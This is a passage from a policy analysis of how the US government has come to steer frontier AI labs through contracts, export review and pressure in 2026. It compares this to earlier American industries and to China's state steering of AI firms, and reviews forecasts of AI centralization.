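People who move between government and the labs can make informal control easier, because a former official knows how seriously to take a request from an old colleague. But these moves may also weaken the government. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that David Sacks had stepped back from daily AI policy, and that another White House AI adviser and the national cyber director's head of policy were about to leave. The labs already understand their technology better than regulators do, as the Council on Foreign Relations'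 *The AI Balance of Power* points out, so a government short of experts has to rely on what the labs tell it.

Cloud providers give governments another way to control labs. Amazon, which supplies Anthropic, took its concerns about Fable 5 to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department does not oversee AI testing. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators", sharing power over releases with the labs and the government. Officials might find a cloud company easier to pressure than a lab, because a provider with large federal contracts could lose more by defying them than by restricting one customer. If the provider did restrict the lab, the lab would again have no government order to challenge.

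### What could loosen it

A new president can cancel an executive order in a day, but the James Madison Institute warns that any choke point becomes a political tool for the administration that inherits it. Trump's record supports the warning. Seventeen months after he scrapped Biden's order, his administration was deciding when two labs could launch their models.

Congress has done little so far, though members have introduced two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Conner wants the next Congress to hold hearings if this one will not. He would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A law like that would limit officials' discretion and give labs a faster way to contest an order, but it would also entrench government control over releases by giving it a much firmer legal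 basis.

Employees have some leverage because a lab depends on know-how that nobody has written down. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard cites this tacit knowledge as a reason coercion could damage what a government wants. Some employees of OpenAI and Google have already sided with Anthropic in a brief, listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that they filed in their personal capacities about two weeks after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. But a researcher who quits one American lab over government control will find the same officials supervising the next one.

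Investors could push a lab to resist the government or to comply. Several, including Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, joined briefs supporting Anthropic. But these investors have social missions, and a more typical shareholder may prefer that the board comply to protect the company's revenue.

Foreign customers can stop relying on American AI companies. At the G7 summit in June, days after Anthropic withdrew its models worldwide, leaders discussed "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American companies. Dean Ball told Axios that the withdrawal showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the administration's program to promote AI exports.

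Some of those customers may choose Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Officials in Washington cannot switch off a copy that a bank in Jakarta runs on its own computers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could help Chinese companies win sales abroad. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), these models create a different dependence, because Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the products and services around them. If American labs lost enough business this way, officials might loosen their control, or they might treat the loss as the geopolitical shock on the Cairo Review's list and tighten it.

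### Direction or improvisation

Officials may have improvised these measures rather than planned them as a staged escalation. Axios described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies, with few published standards. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and said the government had not hired the experts it needed. Adam Thierer said in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* that the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". If he is right, the government's treatment of Anthropic is a poor guide to how it will treat other labs, although its later request to OpenAI is evidence against his view.

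The officials also disagreed among themselves. Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, clashed over who should lead the response to powerful models. The June executive order was a win for safety-minded officials and a loss for Sacks's faction, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Officials' explanations varied too. According to Transformer, one official said Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, but Anthropic got the model back after improving its safeguards.

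Officials' behavior therefore fits improvised bargaining better than it fits a plan. But control can grow without a plan if officials keep part of what they win in each crisis, and the Cairo Review itself predicts that soft nationalization will advance mostly through ad hoc responses. After the February dispute, the Pentagon kept its any-lawful-use clause. After the June dispute, Commerce gave back the models but kept Anthropic's promises of early access and the option of sending another letter.

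The evidence for this pattern is thin. It covers about ten months, two main disputes, and one company that officials openly disliked. In 2025 the government had mostly loosened its control, as the administration dropped Biden's AI rules. A dispute that the government loses would be more informative. If the full D.C. Circuit ruled for Anthropic and the Pentagon then accepted usage limits in a new contract, a lab would have regained the right to set those limits. If the Pentagon lost but every lab still accepted its terms, the ruling would have changed very little.

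## What happened in earlier American industries and in China

The US government directed private industries long before it turned to AI. Five earlier cases show what happened to the owners, the number of companies and the government's control after the first crisis passed. China's government now has strong control over AI companies that it mostly does not own.

| Case | Trigger | Main tools | Who owned | Who decided | How many companies |
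|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–20 | War, poor coordination and a threatened strike | A presidential takeover with guaranteed income for the owners | Private shareholders | A federal director general | Hundreds, run as one system and then handed back |
| RCA, 1919 | A British bid for key radio equipment | Private appeals and a promise of support | General Electric and other private shareholders | The company, with a naval officer at board meetings | One dominant company in long-distance radio |
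| Nuclear weapons, from 1942 | Fear of a German bomb | Public money, secrecy and operating contracts | The government | The Army, then a civilian commission | A few contractors, with two rival design laboratories from 1952 |
| Defense suppliers, 1990s | Falling budgets after the Cold War | Encouragement to merge and help with the costs | Private shareholders | The companies, under pressure from their main customer | 51 large contractors, then 5 |
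| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, from 2008 | The collapse of the housing market | Control by a regulator and money from the Treasury | Private shareholders, with an option for the Treasury on 79.9% | The regulator | 2 before and 2 after |

### Railroads with a guaranteed income

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its railroads employed two million people and made up about a twelfth of the economy, according to Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*. The companies coordinated badly, and their workers were threatening to strike. President Wilson took control of the railroads by proclamation on December 26, under a 1916 army spending law. Two days later he put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration*.

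Railroad shareholders kept their shares under federal control. In the Federal Control Act, the U.S. Congress (1918) promised each railroad a yearly payment of up to its average operating income for the three years to June 1917. The president could set fares and freight rates, order new track and cars, and block any new securities or any dividend above the usual rate. Anyone who knowingly obstructed federal control risked two years in prison.

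Suppose a railroad had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those three years. The government would guarantee it the average, $10 million a year. If the railroad then earned $14 million, the government would keep the extra $4 million, and if it earned $6 million, the government would pay the $4 million shortfall. The owners had lost control of the business, but their income no longer depended on how well it was run.

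Observers expected the railroad owners to fight the takeover in court, but they did not. Hanna attributes this partly to the payments, which most of them thought fair or even generous. The Commerce Department does not appear to have offered Anthropic anything when it took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026.

Congress also required federal control to end within 21 months of a peace treaty, and it described the act as emergency legislation that settled nothing about future policy. Railroad unions campaigned for the government to buy the lines, but Congress refused, and the companies got their railroads back on March 1, 1920. They had less freedom than before, because the law that returned the lines let federal regulators control their profits and rate of return, according to *USRA and Utah Railroads*, a page on a railroad history site. The law also told those regulators to draw up a plan for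 merging the lines into a limited number of systems.

Wilson took over the telephone and telegraph companies in July 1918 through contracts that gave the Post Office control of their operations and revenue. The Post Office merged rival networks, held down wages and provoked a strike, and service got worse. Supporters of public ownership blamed wartime demand, while opponents blamed the management. Hanna, who is sympathetic to public ownership, reports that the government had a bill ready to make the takeover permanent but gave the networks back in 1919.

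### RCA and a monopoly that stopped listening

Radio is probably the closest of these cases to AI. It was a new information technology with obvious military uses, and the government got what it wanted mainly by asking.

In early 1919 the British Marconi company was negotiating with General Electric for exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, the best long-distance radio transmitter of its day. Britain already dominated the world's undersea cables. The US Navy wanted the government to own radio, but Congress would not agree, so naval officers tried to persuade General Electric not to make the deal.

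*History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes how the Navy persuaded General Electric to end its talks with Marconi. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting Navy secretary, asked the company to talk to the department before signing anything. In April two officers, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, met the company's directors in New York. The directors replied that they owed it to their stockholders to recover the money spent on the alternator, and that no American company was able to buy it. At some point Bullard told one of them, Owen Young, in confidence that President Wilson himself wanted an American radio company. The directors then voted to end the talks, though nobody had ordered them to.

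General Electric had spent more than $1 million developing a machine and now had no buyer for it. The Navy helped it draft a charter for a new company. In the draft, the Navy promised to urge Congress to grant a monopoly, and a senior officer would attend board meetings. But Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels would not sign until he had consulted the Cabinet and Congress, and General Electric went ahead without him, buying out the British stake in Marconi's American subsidiary. The British directors were reluctant but agreed to sell, partly because they thought Congress might ban foreign control anyway.

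In October 1919 General Electric used that subsidiary to set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Its articles required every director and officer to be a US citizen, capped foreign voting shares at 20%, and allowed the government to take part in the company's affairs. Bullard became the government's representative and attended 29 of 32 meetings.

Within about a year, the Navy was complaining about the company it had helped create. RCA would not sell vacuum tubes, the key component of new radios, to rival operators or to shipowners who did not rent its equipment or pay for its maintenance service. Hooper protested to Young in December 1920, and Young asked him to be patient. By mid-1921, AT&T and Westinghouse, which might have become competitors, were part-owners of RCA. The Navy then supported a small rival, Federal Telegraph, in a project to build radio stations in China. Young objected,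 and in 1922 RCA ended up with 70% of the joint company set up to build them.

The Navy had very little left to bargain with. It never delivered the monopoly charter, so RCA owed it nothing, and Bullard could speak at board meetings but had no veto. Young complained in 1921 that he knew of no department with the authority to speak for the government on radio. Howeth was a retired Navy captain writing a Navy history, so he may be too hard on RCA. But he quotes the letters at length, and they show the Navy's influence fading quickly.

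Broadcasting then transformed the industry. Americans bought 100,000 radio sets in 1922 and 550,000 the next year, and military demand stopped mattering much. The Commerce Department and later the Federal Communications Commission took over radio policy. The Navy had achieved its main aim of keeping radio out of British control, but the result was a private monopoly that it could not direct.

### The bomb and the contractor-run laboratories

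People who expect a government takeover of AI often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Army nationalized very little, because no private nuclear weapons industry existed in 1942. It spent about $2 billion of public money, owned the sites and the uranium, and hired contractors to run the work. The University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. DuPont built and operated the reactors at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

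The government used the same arrangement for ordinary weapons. Most American munitions in the Second World War came from plants that the government owned and private companies operated, according to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025). The contractor hires the staff and runs the plant from day to day, and the government decides what the plant makes. Washington also made the main decisions for the railroads, although those had private owners and federal managers.

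The government kept control of the bomb program after the war. In 1946 Congress put the program under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the commission a near-total monopoly on making bomb materials. In 1954 the commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, after a hearing that dealt partly with his opposition to a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. Contractors still run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories.

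The nuclear weapons program kept some competition. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, because the physicist Edward Teller and his allies thought Los Alamos was too slow. The University of California managed both, and for decades the two teams competed to design new warheads. A government can therefore have total control and still keep teams competing, if it is willing to pay for more than one.

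### Defense suppliers: from 51 to 5

In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of 20 to 25 defense companies to a dinner that one guest later named the Last Supper. Perry told them that the shrinking budget could not support them all. He encouraged them to merge and offered to cover some of the cost.

The number of large aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 to 5 after the start of the 1990s, by the count in the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The survivors are Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon. The count is a little misleading, because the same report lists several other makers of major weapons, including Oshkosh and Huntington Ingalls. Its figures for single types of weapon are more useful:

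| Weapon | Suppliers in 1990 | In 1998 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

How much of this the Pentagon caused is disputed. Mullins, a former adviser to a deputy defense secretary, argues that the industry would have consolidated without the dinner. The number of companies supplying key defense sectors had already fallen by about two-thirds between 1982 and 1987, mostly while military spending was rising. Mullins also cites research finding that defense mergers followed the merger wave in the wider economy more closely than they did Pentagon spending.

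The Pentagon's report suggests the opposite. It cites a study in which defense mergers averaged $10–11 billion a year when budgets were falling, and $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of budget growth after the September 11 attacks. Mullins makes a good case about the dinner itself, since one evening is unlikely to have transformed an industry. But the government also set the budgets, and in many of these markets it was the only customer. Mullins accepts that the government's encouragement may have sped up the mergers and helped some of them avoid antitrust challenges they deserved.

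The subsidy got most of the criticism at the time. In July 1993 the Pentagon began to let merged companies charge restructuring costs, such as closing plants, to contracts they had taken over from another company. According to an article in Brookings' *Merger Mania*, taxpayers were being "fleeced" and Lockheed Martin alone expected at least $1 billion. *Defense Industry Restructuring* (Cooper 1997), testimony from Congress's auditors, reported much smaller sums. The Pentagon had paid $179.2 million by September 1996 and would have paid about 90% of that under the old rules. The change itself had therefore cost about $18 million, far too little to explain mergers on this scale. The Pentagon's warning that it would not keep every company in business probably mattered more.

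None of this clearly gave the Pentagon more control. Three companies now supply 90% of its missiles, and each is harder to replace than when there were 13 suppliers. Studies have not found a strong link between the mergers and higher prices, but the Pentagon worries about shortages and weaker incentives to innovate. An AI lab that lost favor with the Pentagon would be better off than a missile maker, because it could still sell to other customers.

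### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks and guarantee them for investors. Both had private shareholders and were close to failure in the summer of 2008. On September 6 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put them into conservatorship, a legal status in which the regulator controls a company without owning it. Their boards consented, according to FHFA's *Conservatorship*, though a law passed that July had left them little choice. FHFA says the law let it take any action that was necessary to make the companies sound again and appropriate for carrying on their business.

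The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion. In return, it got preferred shares paying a 10% dividend and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares, according to the Dallas Fed's *After the bust, the long road to housing finance reform*. The usual explanation for the 79.9% figure is that a stake of 80% would have put the companies' debts on the government's books.

In 2012 the government changed the terms so that it took all the profits instead of a fixed dividend. Suppose one of the companies owed 10% on $100 billion of preferred shares and earned $15 billion in a year. Under the old terms it would pay $10 billion and keep $5 billion. Under the new terms it would pay all $15 billion, so it could never save enough to buy back the government's shares and leave government control.

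The two companies had paid the Treasury $292 billion by May 2019, including $191 billion under the profit sweep, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* (2019). That was about $100 billion more than the Treasury had put in. Shareholders sued, and in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the agency had not exceeded its powers as conservator. The government has let the companies keep more of their earnings since 2019, but FHFA describes them as still in conservatorship and says it helps guide their business decisions. The government was making money from the conservatorships, and the 2008 law set no date for ending them, unlike the law under which the government returned the railroads to their owners after 26 months.

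### How well these cases fit AI

These cases can't show how likely the government is to take control of an industry, because they were chosen only because it did. A fairer list would include failures such as the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls, with spare keys kept for investigators. Hardly anyone wanted to buy it, and programmers had already put strong encryption software on the internet. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its limits on exporting such software.

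Encryption was also the only one of these products that anyone could copy for free. The others depended on something scarce that officials could find and control, such as track, patents, uranium or access to the Treasury. Frontier AI also depends on scarce chips and data centers, so those cases are a better guide to control over training than to control over use. Once someone has published a model's weights, the government faces roughly the same problem it had with encryption.

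The railroad bargain would also be hard to repeat. Basing compensation on average past operating income suited companies that earned similar amounts every year. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly lost money while growing very fast, so their owners would get nothing under the same formula. Congress allowed for similar cases in 1918 by letting the president negotiate a different sum for a railroad whose recent income was a plainly unfair measure because of "undeveloped or abnormal conditions". Compensation for a frontier lab would have to be negotiated entirely under an exception like that.

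Any pattern is tentative because there are only five cases, two of them from the same war. Still, private investors kept their shares in every company that existed before the government intervened, except for American Marconi's British shareholders, who sold theirs. The cases differed in how long the control lasted and whether the government could still use it a few years later.

### Control without ownership in China

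China's government has much stronger tools than Washington but has not taken over its leading AI labs. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering".

The clearest tool is model registration. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test whether the model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. By the end of 2024 the agency had registered 302 services. The rules do not cover models that a company keeps for its own research, so the state has a say over release and content but no direct say over training.

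China has a real licensing system, and in one respect it is more open than the American arrangement. Chinese developers can read the rules and the test standard, whereas American developers outside the selected group cannot read the White House's seven-page framework. Chinese officials still have plenty of discretion, and many of the tests are meant to enforce censorship.

The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party branch wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to support these branches. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies, the branch has far weaker formal powers. It certainly gives the party information, but outsiders rarely learn whether it has affected a decision, so it is hard to tell whether it can block one.

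The Chinese state's shareholdings in private tech companies are small but carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes Doubao, one of China's most popular AI assistants. The fund got to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A fund linked to the internet regulator took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. OpenAI's proposed donation of a 5% stake to the American public would be a larger share, but without an agreement on board seats or vetoes it would give officials less say.

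China has put public money into both chips and models. The third round of its main semiconductor fund totaled 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, and a separate 60 billion yuan AI fund followed in January 2025. City governments have bought shares in Zhipu, a leading lab. The Cairo Review reports that the agency in charge of China's largest state-owned companies is pushing them to build more computing capacity, and that the current five-year plan includes government purchases of computing services and a national system to monitor and direct capacity.

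Chinese officials have also intervened in what the companies buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The US government has restricted where American companies may sell chips, but it has not told American labs which brand of chip to train on.

Chinese AI researchers face informal limits on travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told prominent AI entrepreneurs and scientists to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, which had recently released its R1 model, had handed their passports to the company and could not travel freely. These limits keep Chinese researchers in the country, unlike an American clearance rule, which would mostly keep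 foreigners away from secret work.

China's newest measure is still a draft. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would apply to companies that deploy restricted models abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that is already public. It is therefore more permissive than the letter Washington sent Anthropic in June about whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. Until the list is final, companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

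Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu all still develop their own models and compete for users, so government control has not reduced China's AI industry to one or two companies.

### Why Beijing has not gone further

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing holds back from taking over the labs because doing so would damage them. The labs need elite engineers, contact with researchers abroad, paying customers and freedom to experiment. A nationalized lab might lose its best people or spend its time reporting to officials, and then fall behind even with priority access to the state's computers. The article cites policy documents about pay, hiring and support for private companies as signs that officials understand this.

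DeepSeek's history fits the argument. It grew out of a hedge fund, used the fund's money and chips, and became a leading AI lab before the state took much notice of it. State-owned China Telecom trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips in 2024, but few outside developers have shown much interest in it.

Between 2020 and 2022 the Chinese government showed that it would accept heavy losses to make private technology companies obey. Regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, and fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion. They also removed the ride-hailing service Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York. Investors lost hundreds of billions of dollars. Officials have since courted the same entrepreneurs, perhaps because they regret the damage, or only because they got the obedience they wanted.

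Government steering can also hurt a lab's performance. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, months behind schedule. Officials would presumably have left the choice of chips to the engineers if protecting the labs' performance were their overriding aim.

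State ownership can produce good technology. State-owned organizations run China's space program, which in 2019 made the first soft landing on the far side of the Moon, and the Manhattan Project moved quickly. But both had one customer and a fairly clear goal, whereas an AI lab has to keep up with changing methods and serve millions of users. The argument that state ownership hurts performance is plausible for AI, but nobody has tested it on a leading lab.

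A simpler explanation is that Beijing doesn't need to own the labs. The Cairo Review also makes this point, and Cheng and Katzke made the same argument about Washington. If officials hold back because they fear harming the labs, they would probably tolerate some defiance, but if they hold back only because the labs obey, they would probably act quickly when one refuses.

The article's list of what might provoke harsher measures somewhat favors the second explanation. The article first lists a lab that becomes indispensable while resisting guidance, then a serious safety or political incident, a crisis over Taiwan, an American breakthrough, and labs that escape supervision by using computers abroad. Even in these cases, it predicts tighter licensing and direct instructions before any formal seizure.

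It also says there is no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry. American officials disagree. The Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu in January 2025, saying it had helped modernize the Chinese military, and that June a State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting military and intelligence operations. Zhipu rejected the accusation against it, and Washington has an interest in making such accusations. But if they are even partly true, the Chinese state already gets the kind of help from these labs that the Pentagon had to fight Anthropic for.

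A public refusal would be stronger evidence than any of this. No leading Chinese lab is known to have publicly refused a government demand the way Anthropic did in February 2026, and a lab that refused privately would have good reason not to disclose it.

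## Which form of centralization results by default

As used so far, the American measures lead to supervised labs, which stay private and keep competing. The government has taken some decisions away from the labs but hasn't merged any or driven one out of the business. Each of the other forms of centralization would take a further step, such as pooling the labs' chips, backing one lab against the rest, or signing a treaty.

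| Measure | Does it reduce the number of frontier developers? | Decision rights it moves | Who receives them | Form it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory orders | Priority orders don't; an allocation of chips could | Compute, and perhaps permitted use | Defense, Commerce and other agencies acting for the president | Favoured lab or single national project, if officials allocate chips |
| Military contracts and exclusion | Not so far; a ban that reached cloud providers could | Military use, and some influence over training | Defense | Supervised labs |
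| Security clearances | Not directly | Staff on secret work | Defense and the intelligence agencies | Any form that stays inside the United States |
| Export controls and pre-release review | Not so far | Release, and who may use a new model | Commerce, the NSA and White House offices | Supervised labs |
| Public compute, land and power | No | Very little | Energy | Supervised labs, weakly |
| Shareholdings | Not if the stakes are equal | None with a passive stake; any listed decision with a golden share | Treasury, Commerce or a new commission | Supervised labs with equal stakes, a favoured lab with unequal ones |

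### Several labs and several supervisors

The president could cut the number of labs within months by allocating chips, as in the earlier example of Lab A and Lab B. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a more extreme version, in which a government project takes so much compute that nobody else can train a frontier model. This would effectively ban private frontier training, although shareholders would still own the labs. According to the paper, experts disagree about how feasible this is, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

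The Pentagon could get a similar result by making cloud providers drop a lab. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on forecasting, pointed out that Hegseth's original ban on business with Anthropic could have worked this way and ended the company as a frontier lab. But Judge Lin struck down that ban, and no president has ordered an allocation of AI chips.

Different offices also hold the decision rights. The Pentagon sets the terms of military use, Commerce can hold up a release, and the NSA's director determines which models count as covered. A single national project would need one official with authority over all of these decisions, as well as over the labs' chips and researchers. Only the president has authority over all these agencies, and in June 2026 senior officials were still quarreling over who should lead the response to powerful models.

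Security agencies seem to be gaining influence relative to civilian ones. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, worries that testing of frontier models is moving from civilian standards bodies to the national security agencies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). An agency that both tests and buys models may confuse the two jobs. For example, it may want early access to a model for its own operations while telling the lab that the public isn't ready for it. Ball was joining OpenAI at the time, so he had an interest in the matter, but the conflict he describes is real.

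The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $58.5 billion for AI and for the systems that link its forces, of which $46 billion would go to a "sovereign AI Arsenal" and to running frontier models on GenAI.mil. The request would make the Pentagon a much bigger customer of the private labs, but not a serious competitor to them. Although a budget like this could in principle support a government-run lab, part of the money would pay for using the companies' own models, and $46 billion over several years is only about 8% of the $600 billion that OpenAI alone told investors it expected to spend on compute by 2030.

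The Pentagon also has good reason to keep several suppliers. When Claude was the only model on its classified systems, the Pentagon hurried to bring in xAI, OpenAI and Google. A military that depended on one lab would struggle to replace it in a dispute, so it would lose much of its power to set terms.

OpenAI has itself proposed a version of supervised labs. It published a plan for federal regulation the day after President Trump signed the June executive order. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, the plan would have Congress write recent state AI laws into federal law and then override the states. It would also make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, the government's main evaluator of frontier models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has resources no company can copy, such as classified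 intelligence and secure computing environments. OpenAI's support is unsurprising because it would gain a single set of rules and remain independent, but that support makes supervision easier to establish than a merger that the labs would resist.

### How tight supervision can get

The government can restrict the labs' sales only so far before private investors stop funding frontier AI and it has to pay for the work itself. In an essay quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), Ball argues that labs earn back their costs in the few months when a new model is broadly available and still ahead of its rivals. Every week of delay shortens that period. He adds that companies are building data centers for a worldwide market, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve only the 100 or so companies that officials approve.

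Supervision could also reduce the number of labs by accident. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson note that if a market's revenue is more than double the cost of training a model, a second developer can enter and still cover its costs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

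Suppose training costs each lab $10 billion and customers will spend $25 billion. Two equal labs take in $12.5 billion each, and both make a profit. If government delays cut total revenue to $18 billion, each takes in $9 billion and loses $1 billion. One eventually gives up and the survivor collects the full $18 billion, so the delays would have created a near-monopoly even though the government never chose a winner.

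This example probably exaggerates the effect of a review that treats every lab alike. If all the American labs launch a month late, customers may buy a month later. Delays do more damage when they affect only one lab, or when customers switch to a Chinese model while they wait. In the June standoff, Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, which was long enough for a customer to try a competitor but not long enough to ruin Anthropic.

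### Gradual control or a defense industry

Cheng and Katzke's forecast that government control would grow gradually, without a merger of the labs, has held up well since 2024. In one of their invented scenarios, set in 2029, China makes a breakthrough in drone swarms, and the US government responds by requiring clearances for key researchers, putting officials on the labs' boards and issuing permits for the best chips. The labs stay separate. In their most severe scenario, set in 2035, the government buys out a single biotech startup whose AI could design bioweapons, moves its staff into a national agency and bans similar research elsewhere, but the frontier labs still do not merge.

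The actual measures were less gradual than forecast. Officials went almost directly from voluntary testing to a blacklist and a worldwide shutdown, then partly retreated. The forecast is also hard to disprove, because nearly any new government measure can be taken as evidence for it.

The Cairo Review article makes the more specific prediction that the labs will resemble defense contractors, with private owners, classified work, cleared staff, mandatory reporting and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis. A direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and antitrust that officials could not settle quickly. The article came out in June 2026, after the Pentagon dispute and the export order, so it gets less credit than Cheng and Katzke for being consistent with those events.

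The comparison with defense contractors describes government control well but the labs' finances poorly, because the labs earn very little from the Pentagon. Labs also can't separate their secret and public models as easily as Boeing separates its products, selling airliners to anyone and stealth aircraft only to the government. If military orders became a large part of the labs' income, a fall in the defense budget could push them to merge, as it did with defense suppliers in the 1990s.

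### Aschenbrenner's national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, expected much more centralization. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, an essay from 2024, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He described roughly this path:

1. AI systems do something frightening, such as hacking critical systems or helping novices make bioweapons.
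2. Scientists, executives and officials come to agree that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, is close. The discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the labs may add to the alarm.
3. The labs agree, more or less voluntarily, to join a national effort, and Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power.
4. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

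Aschenbrenner thought the government would probably not need to literally nationalize the labs. It might instead contract with them as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, through a joint venture that includes the cloud providers. His view of contracts is close to the Cairo Review's, but in his forecast the labs stop competing to build the most capable model.

His three main reasons were that a private company cannot protect model weights from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, that no chief executive should personally command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that competing labs would rush safety decisions that a single project could take more time to make.

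His deadline has not passed. The first step has partly happened. Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and the security agencies have become much more involved. But the labs show no sign of merging. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and any merger would have to satisfy its new investors. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and xAI is now a division of the rocket company SpaceX, according to the investment platform Webull. Officials would have to separate these two labs from their parent companies to merge them, or include the parents too.

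### One leader in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumes a different industry structure, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain leads its American rivals by 3–9 months. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model weights. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and OpenBrain's Pentagon contract soon requires security clearances for everyone who works on its models. The president considers nationalization, but his advisers warn that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs".

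OpenBrain is by then a favored lab. Officials also draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take its rivals' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the one where OpenBrain slows down, the government combines the leading projects into a single national project built around OpenBrain, which was already ahead. The government also brings in outside researchers and shares control with the company's leaders through an oversight committee.

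The actual race is much closer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026, and about a week later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on Artificial Analysis's index in late October. These rankings cover only models that the testers can use, so one lab could have a bigger lead with models it keeps private.

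AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by some of the scenario's creators, revises this assumption. It notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and in its new scenario OpenBrain's two strongest rivals are only one month behind.

Real politics has also differed from the scenario, in which OpenBrain's leaders want to please the president and the president protects the company from rivals who want to slow it down. In 2026, the government imposed its harshest measures on Anthropic, one of the leading labs. Officials may therefore favour a cooperative lab over the one with the best model.

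### Whether one project is inevitable

Hadshar and Davidson think a single Western project is plausible but not inevitable, and they answer three arguments for its inevitability.

One argument for centralization is that fewer companies can afford training as it gets more expensive. Even so, more than one could remain. Revenue may support several developers, competition may produce enough new ideas to justify the duplicated spending, and antitrust law discourages monopoly.

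Another argument is that the first lab to automate AI research could improve its models so quickly that nobody catches up. Hadshar and Davidson take this risk seriously but think the government could limit it. It could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best one. It could also require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. No American official has imposed either kind of rule, so competition is currently almost the only constraint on a leading lab.

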